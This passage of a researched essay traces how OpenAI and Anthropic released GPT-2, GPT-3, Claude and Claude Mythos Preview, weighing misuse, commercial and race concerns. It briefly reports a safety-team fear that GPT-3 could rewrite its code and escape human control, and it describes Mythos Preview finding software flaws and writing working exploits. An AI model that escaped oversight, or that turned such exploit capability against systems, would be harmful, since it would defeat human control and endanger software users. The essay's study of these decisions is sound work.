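Despite his humility about forecasts, Clark still made confident ones. In answers to Politico in March 2025, which Willison quotes, he promised that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" about how fast powerful AI was arriving, and he predicted systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. This was a forecast about capabilities, whereas his essay had been most sceptical about forecasts of harm. He also remained willing to warn the public about new models, whatever he had come to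 think of the GPT-2 announcement. Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reported that in April 2026, days after Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to selected organisations, he told a conference in Washington that other systems as powerful would follow and that the world needed to get ready.

Of the seven people who signed that announcement, Brundage has defended it most firmly in public, and Clark has criticized it in the most detail. Brundage stayed at OpenAI when Clark and the Amodeis left to found Anthropic.

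## GPT-3 in 2020, released through an API

GPT-3 was the last major model that OpenAI released while Anthropic's future founders worked there. OpenAI published a paper about it in May 2020 but, unlike with GPT-2, did not publish the weights and offered access through an API instead. The company opened a private trial in June and licensed the model to Microsoft in September. By the end of the year, Dario Amodei and his colleagues had resigned.

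GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the full GPT-2. OpenAI built it in much the same way and trained it on about 50 times as much text, by Shevlane's account. A user could type a few English words with their French translations, add one more English word, and often get the right French word back. GPT-2 had usually needed fine-tuning to do anything interesting on a particular task. People could use much of GPT-3's ability just by sending and receiving text, which made an API a more practical way to offer it.

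### Who wrote the paper, and what it says about misuse

The OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3 has 31 authors, six of whom later co-founded Anthropic. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann were two of the four who shared first place. The other four co-founders on the paper were Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who is listed second to last. Daniela Amodei and Miles Brundage, who had both signed the GPT-2 announcement, are not listed. The list is good evidence of who built and studied the model, but it doesn't show who decided how to release it.

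Brown and his co-authors wrote more calmly about misuse than OpenAI had in February 2019. They said they were discussing the harms to encourage research on them, not because they thought the harms necessarily outweighed the benefits. Their list of possible misuses overlapped with the 2019 list but also included fraudulent academic essays and abuse of legal and governmental processes. They found that people had trouble telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones, and called this "a concerning milestone".

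OpenAI's staff continued to monitor forums where people discuss disinformation and computer fraud. After the early talk about misusing GPT-2, they found fewer experiments and no successful deployments, and concluded that the threat from people with low or moderate skills was "not immediate". OpenAI also consulted professional analysts about state-backed groups, after mostly leaving the study of those groups to others in 2019. It reported no discernible change in the operations of groups that might benefit from language models.

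Unreliable output was part of the explanation. Brown and his co-authors imagined a disinformation bot that writes coherently 99 per cent of the time. Someone would still have to read its output to catch the other 1 per cent, which would limit how large the operation could grow. They expected that researchers would eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious people more.

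This was better evidence than OpenAI had when it withheld GPT-2, and it suggested a smaller immediate danger. Yet OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights indefinitely. The hundredfold increase in size was a good reason for caution, since each step in the GPT-2 release had only doubled or tripled the model's size. The findings on misuse can't explain the decision by themselves, and the paper's section on misuse doesn't discuss how OpenAI should release the model.

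### The delayed paper

Cameron, the pseudonymous senior member of OpenAI, told Shevlane that GPT-3 had existed "for a long time" before the paper appeared. He said OpenAI had delayed publication as "one of the things we could do for AGI stuff". He said the delay lasted months, which "doesn't really count", and described the strain of waiting when another lab might publish first.

OpenAI also tried to attract less attention than it had with GPT-2. Cameron said the responsible course had seemed to be "a really big, dull paper" full of graphs and analysis. The paper gave little prominence to samples of the model's writing. OpenAI published no blog post about it, and the researchers announced it themselves on Twitter.

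Cameron didn't explain what he meant by "AGI stuff". Shevlane infers that OpenAI's staff worried, as many people concerned about AGI do, that capabilities would advance faster than safety research. If he is right, OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper partly because it feared speeding up the field, a reason it had not given for withholding GPT-2. But the evidence is one anonymous recollection, and it doesn't show which of Anthropic's future founders agreed.

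In early 2016, Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman debated how much to tell people about the progress of AI, according to Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, a Wall Street Journal article from March 2026. Brockman wanted to inform the American public. Amodei doubted that it was wise to broadcast the most bullish views and thought it better to tell the government first. The quiet GPT-3 paper fits Amodei's view better than the press campaign for GPT-2 does, which suggests that he might have preferred the quieter approach.

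Competitors can learn what works even from a dull paper. Connor Leahy, who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, told Shevlane that before GPT-3 most researchers had thought it silly to make models bigger for its own sake. He thought this prejudice had usefully slowed progress, and that OpenAI "just torched all of that". His objection applies to publishing the results at all, so neither an API nor a staged release of the weights would have addressed it.

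### From internal tool to product

The API began as a way for OpenAI's own staff to use GPT-3. Cameron dated it to about January 2020, when researchers noticed that they learned more about their large models if more colleagues could try them. People soon realised it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI the year before, and Cameron said OpenAI had "a slight incentive to try and make some money" and to show Microsoft that it could.

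OpenAI announced the API on 11 June 2020. Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder signed the post, and none of them later co-founded Anthropic. VentureBeat reported that the service was free for the first two months, but only for customers that OpenAI had approved. Companies such as Reddit and the study-aid maker Quizlet had tried it beforehand, as had researchers at the Middlebury Institute, which had studied extremist uses of GPT-2.

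The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) began with the point that OpenAI had withheld its text generator in 2019 for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 seven months earlier and was now keeping GPT-3's weights to itself. But the company had become more willing to let outsiders use its best model.

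The API also undid the effort to keep GPT-3 quiet. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned the model between 12 and 22 July. The rate rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours around 20 July, nearly two months after the paper came out. In the most popular tweets, early users showed GPT-3 writing working software. Shevlane points out that the researchers had wanted to avoid attention, but a product needs publicity.

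### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for releasing an API instead of open-sourcing the models. The first was revenue to pay for research, safety and policy work. The second was access, because the models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller ones could use an API. The third was control over misuse. Since it was hard to predict what people would do with the models, OpenAI thought it "inherently safer to release them via an API and broaden access over time".

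Cost was one reason to release GPT-3 through an API, even though Brown and his co-authors had described the model as surprisingly efficient once trained. They estimated that generating 100 pages of text used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth of energy. But running the model first requires buying or renting enough machines to hold it, which Leahy estimated would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. An API spreads that expense over many customers.

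This is a good argument for offering an API, but not for withholding the weights, since OpenAI could have released those too. It also doesn't apply to the smaller versions. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, and the four smallest, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, were close in size to the four versions of GPT-2 that anyone could already download. OpenAI therefore had the models it needed for another staged release. The small ones were probably somewhat better than their GPT-2 counterparts, but it is hard to believe they were much more dangerous.

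Only revenue and control over misuse were reasons to keep the weights private, and they are difficult to tell apart from outside because charging for a model and stopping fraudsters both require control over who uses it. Robin, the pseudonymous member of OpenAI's policy team, saw the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". Cameron's account of the API's origins gives more weight to research and money. Both accounts may be accurate, since they describe different parts of the company.

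### How the API replaced staged release

In 2019 OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by model size. With the GPT-3 API, it offered its most powerful model from the start and staged access by user. OpenAI could watch what each group did with the model it was worried about before admitting the next group.

By September 2020, developers had to pass a review before launching an application. OpenAI asked who the users would be, how the developer would deal with misuse, and how open-ended the application was. It considered an application especially risky if it let anyone generate unlimited text from any prompt. Developers could reduce the risk by, for example, having a person check the output or limiting its length and subject. OpenAI could also scan the text going into and out of the model and cut off customers who broke the rules, neither of which it could do with GPT-2 after publishing the weights.

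Anyone with GPT-2's weights could repeat Middlebury's propaganda experiment by fine-tuning the model in private. The API also let users adapt models to their own data, but only through OpenAI. OpenAI had warned in its 2019 report that an easy interface might attract less skilled misusers. The API was such an interface, but OpenAI could see the people using it.

These checks didn't prevent every serious abuse. In 2021 a product from Latitude, a start-up with API access, generated sexual material about children, and OpenAI began developing automated moderation for such problems, according to SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Karen Hao's 2025 book about OpenAI. The lists of expected misuses in the GPT-2 announcement and the GPT-3 paper hadn't included this. The incident is a strong argument for keeping the power to intervene, and it shows that approving a customer doesn't determine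 what the customer's users will do.

OpenAI widened access gradually. VentureBeat reported that more than 300 applications used GPT-3 by March 2021. On 18 November 2021, 17 months after the launch, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for developers in the countries it supported. It credited progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter, reviews of applications and monitoring. The Amodeis and Clark had left OpenAI almost a year earlier, so the decision isn't evidence of what they would have done.

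OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. OpenAI (2020) announced on 22 September that Microsoft could use the model in its own products and services, while other customers would keep their access through the API. The announcement doesn't mention misuse, and it doesn't state whether Microsoft would hold a copy of the weights or which of OpenAI's rules Microsoft would have to follow. Anthropic's future founders were still at OpenAI when it made this deal, but none of them signed the announcement, which OpenAI published under its own name.

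### Copies and outside scrutiny

An API gives a developer control only while nobody publishes an equivalent model. Students had copied GPT-2 within months, but GPT-3 was much harder to copy. Training it took more than 100 times as much computation, and the model was too big for a single processor, so engineers had to split it across many machines.

Leahy tried to replicate GPT-3 anyway, because he now thought that researchers needed its weights to understand how such models work before more dangerous ones arrived. He worked with EleutherAI, a loose collective of volunteers that he helped to lead. The group first used computing lent by Google, but Google could not provide enough for a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company, then agreed to buy processors for the project, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed them. EleutherAI published a model with 6 billion parameters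 in summer 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. By then GPT-3 was about two years old, and it was still almost nine times larger than EleutherAI's second model.

Cameron, an insider, had expected OpenAI's lead to last "a year, at best", but GPT-3 stayed out of general circulation for longer. This was probably due more to the expense of copying it than to any agreement among researchers. But two competitors, Cohere and AI21, did follow OpenAI's example by selling access to similar models through APIs, with similar rules on use. Shevlane found that many mentions of AI21 in the company's terms of use linked to OpenAI's Charter.

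The API solved part of the problem academics had complained about in 2019. They could now test the most powerful model without buying machines for it, and OpenAI didn't have to trust them with a copy. But they couldn't examine its parameters, which Leahy wanted to do. OpenAI also wrote that it was "constantly upgrading" the technology behind the API, which suits customers but can make an experiment hard to repeat.

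OpenAI also chose who got access to GPT-3. In September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme and was starting with "a very limited number", with priority for research on fairness and representation. It already had results from Middlebury, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers at the last two had developed Grover but had not got the access to GPT-2 they wanted. This was an improvement on the four partner groups for GPT-2, but researchers still needed OpenAI's permission to check its claims about safety.

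### What the founders said, and the reported disputes

Clark made his clearest public comment on access to models like GPT-3 in March 2021, after he had left OpenAI. In his newsletter, which Shevlane quotes, he criticised Google for supporting EleutherAI. He wrote that Google was "enabling the release of a class of models with some non-trivial ethical challenges" in a way that let it avoid accountability. He wanted to know whether Google had actually decided to release such models. An EleutherAI member replied that the manager of Google's programme knew exactly what they were doing.

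Clark's complaint is mostly about who takes responsibility. He evidently thought that publishing a GPT-3-like model required a deliberate decision by someone who would answer for it. This doesn't necessarily mean he wanted a few companies to keep all large models to themselves, and Shevlane notes that Clark had pressed governments to pay for academics to train their own. The record contains very little from Dario Amodei about access to GPT-3 at the time, and nothing that shows whether he favoured the API.

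The closest description of Amodei's position is in "Gods and Demons", a chapter of Hao's 2025 book, where she characterises his view as "accelerating AI development while throttling AI adoption". She also reports that after GPT-2 he argued for scaling up language models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, and that Sam Altman agreed. On this account, Amodei wanted OpenAI to get ahead and use the lead to make its models safe. That would explain the delayed paper and would also have given him a reason to object to a product launched within weeks of it.

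It is less clear whether he did object. SuperSummary paraphrases Hao as writing that OpenAI's safety team considered the API especially dangerous because GPT-3 was good at writing code. The team feared that such a program might rewrite its own code and escape human control. OpenAI launched the API anyway, and the team lost most of its later arguments for tighter controls. This fear was about what the model itself might do, so it differs from the misuse described in the paper and from the worry about a race.

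The guide's account is second-hand and careless in at least one place. It calls Dario Amodei the head of safety, but Fortune (2025) lists him as vice-president of research and his sister Daniela as vice-president of safety and policy. Her title suggests that the API's risks were part of her job, but no published account seems to record what she advised. The guide also doesn't name the people who raised the alarm about code.

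Hagey, who spoke to current and former employees of both companies, describes years of quarrels between the Amodeis, Brockman and Altman over power, credit and who could work on language models. She reports no fight over the API. She would probably have mentioned a major one in an article about the feud if her sources had brought it up, so this is some evidence that the API was not the main cause of the split. Shevlane, writing no later than early 2022, found that the people who left hadn't publicly criticised OpenAI. Onlookers had inferred that they objected to its commercial incentives, and usually cited the API as an example.

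Hagey describes a memo that Dario Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. In it, Amodei contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company and thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. He evidently thought OpenAI was too commercial, but since he wanted a company to be one-quarter commercial, he didn't object in principle to selling access to a model.

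### GPT-2 and GPT-3 compared

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI withheld | Weights of the three larger models | Weights of all eight models |
| For how long | Nearly nine months for the full model | No end date |
| Evidence on misuse | Selected samples at first; later, tests on readers, partners' studies and forum monitoring | Tests on readers, forum monitoring and advice from threat analysts |
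| Who could use the largest model | A few journalists and four partner groups, then everyone | Approved applicants, then any developer in a supported country |
| Whether OpenAI could reverse the release | No, once it had published the weights | Yes, by limiting or ending access |

OpenAI changed its approach to releasing weights completely with GPT-3. In 2019 it had treated publication as the normal outcome and secrecy as a delay it had to justify. By 2020 it treated private weights as normal, after finding less sign of misuse than it had once feared. The most obvious change was in its commercial motive, although the jump in capability also matters.

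OpenAI kept its practice of letting people in gradually and watching what they did, and it worked better than before. The waiting list lasted 17 months and must have lost OpenAI some customers, which suggests that safety concerns had a real influence, though a shortage of computing power could also explain the wait. GPT-3 was a commercial release, and OpenAI kept its 2019 caution about misuse but gave up its commitment to publish the model eventually. It also released its later language models through the API, including GPT-3.5, which developers could use before ChatGPT existed.

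The API did much less to limit competition. OpenAI could close a customer's account, but its rivals had already seen what GPT-3 could do. SuperSummary, again paraphrasing Hao, reports that the API's launch set off a rush of interest in large language models at Google, Facebook and Chinese technology companies.

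## Claude in 2022, held back before ChatGPT

Dario Amodei had been one of several people at OpenAI with a say in how to release GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2022 he faced a similar decision as chief executive of Anthropic. The company was little more than a year old and had about 50 employees when it finished training a chatbot, Claude, which Perrigo describes as far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before. That summer Amodei decided not to release it, and his staff kept testing it internally. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, on 30 November. Claude came out in March 2023, according to NDTV.

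Perrigo presents the decision as Dario Amodei's own, so it is better evidence about him than the GPT-2 announcement, which seven people signed. It shows little about Jack Clark or Daniela Amodei, whose advice Perrigo doesn't report.

### What Anthropic said, and when

Anthropic did not announce Claude in 2022. It first explained the delay in *Core views on AI safety*, a statement of its beliefs published on 8 March 2023. The company wrote that it had trained an early version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

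Just before that passage, Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish work on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. The passage itself doesn't mention a race, but elsewhere in the statement Anthropic warned that rapid progress might set off races in which companies or countries deploy systems they can't trust.

Amodei was more explicit later. In 2024 he told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In an early 2025 interview, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that Anthropic was unsure of the "safety properties" of such a new technology and unsure that it wanted to be the company that started a race. In February 2026 he told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath that a release might have started an arms race and left too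 little time to build such systems safely, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026).

Amodei gave all three explanations after ChatGPT had started a race, when his fear looked prescient. In the last two interviews, he also offered the delay as proof of sincerity, which gave him a reason to describe it favourably. The Council's president had asked for examples to counter the cynical view that Anthropic's mission was marketing, and Kamath had told him that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good.

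Some evidence suggests that Amodei held this view before ChatGPT. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic's researchers warned that the industry's incentives would push companies to deploy large models without knowing everything they could do. The pseudonymous writer Gwern has said that he discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and came away believing that the company meant to let others release first to avoid contributing to a race. Gwern made this public only later and may have misremembered or misunderstood, but Amodei probably did not invent the reason afterwards.

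The accounts differ on dates. Anthropic says it trained Claude in the spring, Perrigo says it finished the chatbot in the summer, and Amodei put the delay at "roughly six months". Six months fits a decision in late August or September and a release in March. Counting from the spring, the delay was closer to a year. Most likely, the spring model needed more work before anyone could consider it a product.

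### Why a race called for silence

Amodei described the situation in 2022 as a "one-time overhang". Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the new models were, but most people could not. The first company to release a good chatbot would show everyone else what was possible, which could happen only once. Rivals would then put more money and staff into their own systems and hurry to launch them, leaving less time for testing.

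He also compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners can each betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both betray than if they both stay silent. In Amodei's comparison, the AI companies are the prisoners, and the market rewards those that take risks. Anthropic in effect stayed silent by holding back Claude, then released it after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

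Anthropic held Claude back because it was concerned about an AI race, whereas OpenAI said it withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because people might misuse the weights. Anthropic could have reduced the risk of misuse by offering Claude through an API, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, but that would not have reduced the risk of a race.

The reasons also imply different conditions for ending a delay. OpenAI spent 2019 looking for evidence of misuse and found little. A company that fears starting a race has to watch its competitors instead. "We waited until someone else did," Amodei told Kamath, and after that Anthropic felt free to release Claude. By this reasoning, Anthropic didn't need to learn anything new about Claude's safety first. The delay would last only until another company released a good chatbot, much as the staged release of GPT-2 depended on every group that could copy the model also holding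 it back.

The fear of a race also explains why Anthropic was so quiet. OpenAI briefed journalists about GPT-2 and published samples because it wanted the public to know what such models could do. If Anthropic had announced an impressive chatbot but not released it, rivals would still have learned much of what Anthropic wanted to keep from them. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" even when it didn't publish the underlying work. This fits the doubts Amodei expressed in 2016 about broadcasting the most bullish views of AI, and the deliberately dull GPT-3 paper of 2020.

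But Anthropic's silence meant that outsiders could not test Claude or dispute the decision in 2022, and other companies could not follow an example they didn't know about. OpenAI had avoided these problems by publicizing its decision on GPT-2. In 2018 Clark and Amodei had both put their names to a report asking anyone who withheld research to explain why in public. Anthropic gave its explanation only after it had begun to deploy Claude.

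### Could Anthropic have launched Claude in 2022?

Tom Brown, a lead author of the GPT-3 paper who later co-founded Anthropic, gave a more practical account of the delay in an August 2025 interview, which Y Combinator's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025) summarises. In mid-2022 Anthropic built a version of Claude for the workplace chat program Slack. It held this version back partly because it was uncertain about the effect on society and partly because its serving infrastructure, the computers and software that run a model for customers, was underdeveloped. Brown's exact words aren't given, so it isn't clear from the summary which reason mattered more.

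The timing supports him. By Amodei's account, ChatGPT's release had started the race, and Anthropic no longer had a reason to wait. Yet Anthropic took more than three months after that to release Claude, about half of the whole delay. If Claude had been ready for the public in the summer, Anthropic could presumably have launched it before Christmas. Something else must have delayed it during the winter, most likely the state of the product, further safety testing or a shortage of computing power.

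OpenAI's experience shows how hard a launch would have been. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that after ChatGPT came out, "every single system you can imagine breaking, broke". Even the login system became a bottleneck, and engineers rushed to make the program that ran the model more efficient. OpenAI had by then been serving language models to customers for more than two years, with Microsoft's backing, while Anthropic had about 50 people and no such experience.

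However, a company short of computing power can still release a product on a smaller scale than a free website for millions of people. Anthropic could have admitted customers gradually, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, or shown the chatbot publicly to attract investors, who would have paid for more computers. A young company that lacked only capacity would have had good reason to do so, and Anthropic's decision not to is some of the best evidence that it was worried about a race.

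Claude was unfinished, but that doesn't explain much about why Anthropic held it back, since ChatGPT was unfinished too. According to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, some of OpenAI's employees were nervous about rushing it out, but Sam Altman went ahead, hoping to beat a competitor and to see how ordinary people would use it. Altman and Amodei both had chatbots that their staff had doubts about, but Altman released his while Amodei waited. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since Altman had a larger company behind him, but it suggests that they differed in how much uncertainty they would accept.

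The remaining possibility is that Anthropic had no business to launch. Amodei told Fortune that the founders started the company with no idea how they would make money, "or when, or under what conditions". Brown said in his interview, which InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder* transcribes, that the seven founders didn't know whether they would make a product at all. But both were talking about the company's beginnings in 2021, and the Slack version shows that it had a possible product a year later. Anthropic also wouldn't have needed a sales team to release a free chatbot.

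The lack of a business plan matters more for judging how much Amodei thought he was giving up. He now says the delay was "very commercially expensive" and probably cost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo puts the likely cost in billions of dollars. But in 2022 even OpenAI didn't foresee how popular a chatbot would be. Brockman said OpenAI had paid about 200 people to test ChatGPT, and that he was surprised anyone loved the model behind it. Amodei may have thought he was giving up much less than he describes today. Still, he could hardly have expected Claude to start an arms race without also expecting it to impress people.

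How much Anthropic gave up matters because people have treated the delay as evidence that it takes safety seriously. In 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper on how AI companies can show their commitment to safety through costly words and actions, and it used Claude's delay as an example. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety saw the decision the same way. A costly act is informative because an insincere company would be unwilling to do it. If Anthropic couldn't have served many customers anyway, it gave up less, and the delay is weaker evidence of its priorities.

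Records from the summer of 2022 could distinguish between these explanations. A launch plan that Amodei cancelled while the computers were available would strongly support his account. Engineering records would show when Anthropic began building systems to serve the public. If that work started only after ChatGPT, the poor infrastructure was probably a result of the decision to wait. If engineers had been struggling with the infrastructure since the spring, it was more likely a cause. It would also help to know what the safety tests found and whether they changed the release date. Messages to investors would be especially useful, because Anthropic had to explain to them why it wasn't selling its best model.

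Without such records, the most likely account is that Amodei did decide against a summer release because he feared a race, and that the decision was easier because a launch would have been difficult. The practical problems better explain the delay in the months after ChatGPT.

### Did the delay prevent anything?

A race began anyway, and Anthropic may have helped start it. Reuters reported in June 2026 that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot had reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022 (carried by Daily Sabah as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, 2026). Four people familiar with the matter said Altman immediately told staff to prepare a competing product as fast as possible. One recalled a sudden demand to release it within two weeks.

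Some OpenAI employees were already working on a "super-assistant", and the co-founder John Schulman was reportedly developing a chat interface separately. OpenAI's leaders had at one point considered launching an assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. If the report is right, the rumours affected when OpenAI released a chatbot, and perhaps which model it used, but OpenAI would probably have released one within months anyway.

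Brockman explained the timing differently. GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022, and he was sure it would change the world. He wanted to release a chatbot based on the weaker GPT-3.5 first, so that OpenAI's systems would be ready for GPT-4 in March. He didn't mention Anthropic. The two accounts are compatible, since the need to test the infrastructure explains why OpenAI would launch something before GPT-4, and fear of a rival explains the sudden two-week deadline. Reuters relied on anonymous sources at a time when the companies were competing to go public, but it had four of them, which is a fair number, and Briefly also mentions Altman's wish to beat a competitor.

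Before the Reuters story, a reader discussing Anthropic's 2023 statement on the forum LessWrong suggested that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in large part because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. He called this his best guess but gave it only about a 30 per cent chance, because there were many other possible explanations. The later reporting confirms that OpenAI had heard of Claude and hurried as a result, but it describes rumours rather than a demonstration, and it shows that OpenAI had already begun work on a chatbot.

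Another reader replied that Anthropic could have put pressure on OpenAI and still have shown restraint. He ranked a company's options by how much they speed up the field, from least to most: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors find out about, publicising one, and releasing one with a lot of publicity. Anthropic meant to keep its model secret, but competitors found out about it.

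Whether the delay postponed the race therefore depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. If it had released Claude in late August and set off the same reaction, the race would have started about three months earlier, which is consistent with Amodei's claim that "the world probably gained a few months". If Anthropic had never built Claude, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023, and the race would have started more than three months later. On these assumptions, building the model brought the race forward by about as much time as withholding it delayed it. Both figures are rough, because a little-known company's chatbot might not have caused the same excitement as ChatGPT, and OpenAI had only considered the March date.

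Anthropic says it needed the model for safety research. In its 2023 statement, it argued that some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. It also argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers who stayed far behind the leading companies could not study them. It acknowledged a difficult trade-off, because safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. The events of November 2022 illustrate this problem. Withholding a model limits what customers can do with it, but rivals may still react if they learn it exists. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which made it hard to keep the model secret from that company.

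"I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told Perrigo about the decision to hold Claude back, "but it's not totally clear-cut." Perrigo adds that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had worried about for years. If so, releasing Claude earlier might have alerted them sooner, which counts slightly against the delay.

### The policy of releasing only second-best models

People who spoke to Amodei in Anthropic's early years understood the delay as part of a general policy. In Gwern's version, which is the most detailed, Anthropic would invest heavily in larger models and build some that matched or beat any in the world, so that it could do safety research on them. But it would release only second-best models to the public, and would wait for a competitor to release something stronger before catching up, so that it could stay relevant without contributing to a race.

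Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly also believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier, the level of the best models available. A critic of the company says that Nishad Singh, an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, believed this too. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic.

Anthropic seemed to act accordingly with the first two versions of Claude. Gwern noted that Claude 2 could read longer texts than its rivals but was otherwise much weaker than GPT-4. But even the first release is a doubtful case. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was "smaller", which one LessWrong reader took to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead.

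When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it was by some measures the most capable model available to the public, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Some people who had believed in the policy thought Amodei had broken his word. Anthropic employees replied that the company had never made a commitment. One said the company had talked about thinking carefully about when to release models, but that these were clearly "just general thoughts about strategy". He had joined after 2022 and had hardly heard of the supposed promise before Claude 3. Others told a critic that holding back might have been the company's practice for a while, without ever being an explicit policy.

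In its 2023 statement, Anthropic explained one past decision and said it wanted to be thoughtful about demonstrations, but it didn't promise to stay behind its competitors. Anyone who relied only on what Anthropic published had no grounds to expect it to hold back Claude 3. The private conversations are harder to dismiss, because two or three people with different interests came away with much the same impression. This suggests that Amodei said something fairly strong, though he may have been describing a plan that they took for a promise. The evidence doesn't show that he meant to mislead them.

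In the conversation Anthropic published, one of the founders said an important early lesson was to "make less promises and keep more of them", and Amodei told Kamath much the same. That is a sensible rule for a company in a fast-moving field, but it also means that investors and recruits who want to know what Anthropic will do have to rely on what its leaders tell them in private, where a strategy can easily sound like a commitment.

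Amodei's stated reason for the 2022 delay doesn't support a permanent policy of releasing second-best models. If the overhang could occur only once, ChatGPT had ended it. By March 2024 the race had been under way for more than a year, so Claude 3 could not start it but could still speed it up, which Moskovitz and Gwern thought Anthropic had meant to avoid. By then Amodei was arguing that a company had to compete in the market to pull others towards better safety practices, and Anthropic had tied its releases to limits on dangerous capabilities rather than to what rivals had already released.

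The cost of training also made it harder for Anthropic to withhold models. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that he expected the leading models of 2024 to cost about $1 billion. Anthropic had to raise that money from investors or earn it from customers, and both had reason to prefer the company with the best model. When it withheld Claude in 2022, it had no established business to lose.

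## Claude Mythos in 2026, released to selected users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had built, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic had kept quiet about the chatbot it held back in 2022, but this time it published a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) of more than 240 pages, a technical account of how the model attacks software, and the names of the main organisations that would get the model.

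### What Anthropic announced

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that turned out to be unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash a computer or take control of it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

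Anthropic released Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, which restricted participants to cybersecurity work. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

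According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company used programs called classifiers to flag partners' requests for possible misuse, such as writing computer worms. It let flagged exchanges continue because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers. The safety of the release therefore depended mostly on which partners Anthropic had chosen.

### The evidence, compared with 2019

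Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* how Anthropic's researchers put the model on an isolated computer with a program's source code and asked it, in effect, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a working demonstration. Each copy of the model started from a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000.

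Mythos Preview turned flaws in one version of the Firefox web browser into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic describes the test in the system card as 250 trials, which would make Mythos Preview's success rate about 72 per cent. The test was easier than a real attack because the researchers left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. Nearly every successful run also relied on the same two flaws, though Mythos Preview still beat the older models after the researchers removed them.

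In another test, the researchers ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets. Some of Anthropic's engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit by morning. In 2019 OpenAI had found that the unskilled people talking about misusing GPT-2 posed little immediate threat. The engineers' result is evidence that a much better model could make such people more dangerous.

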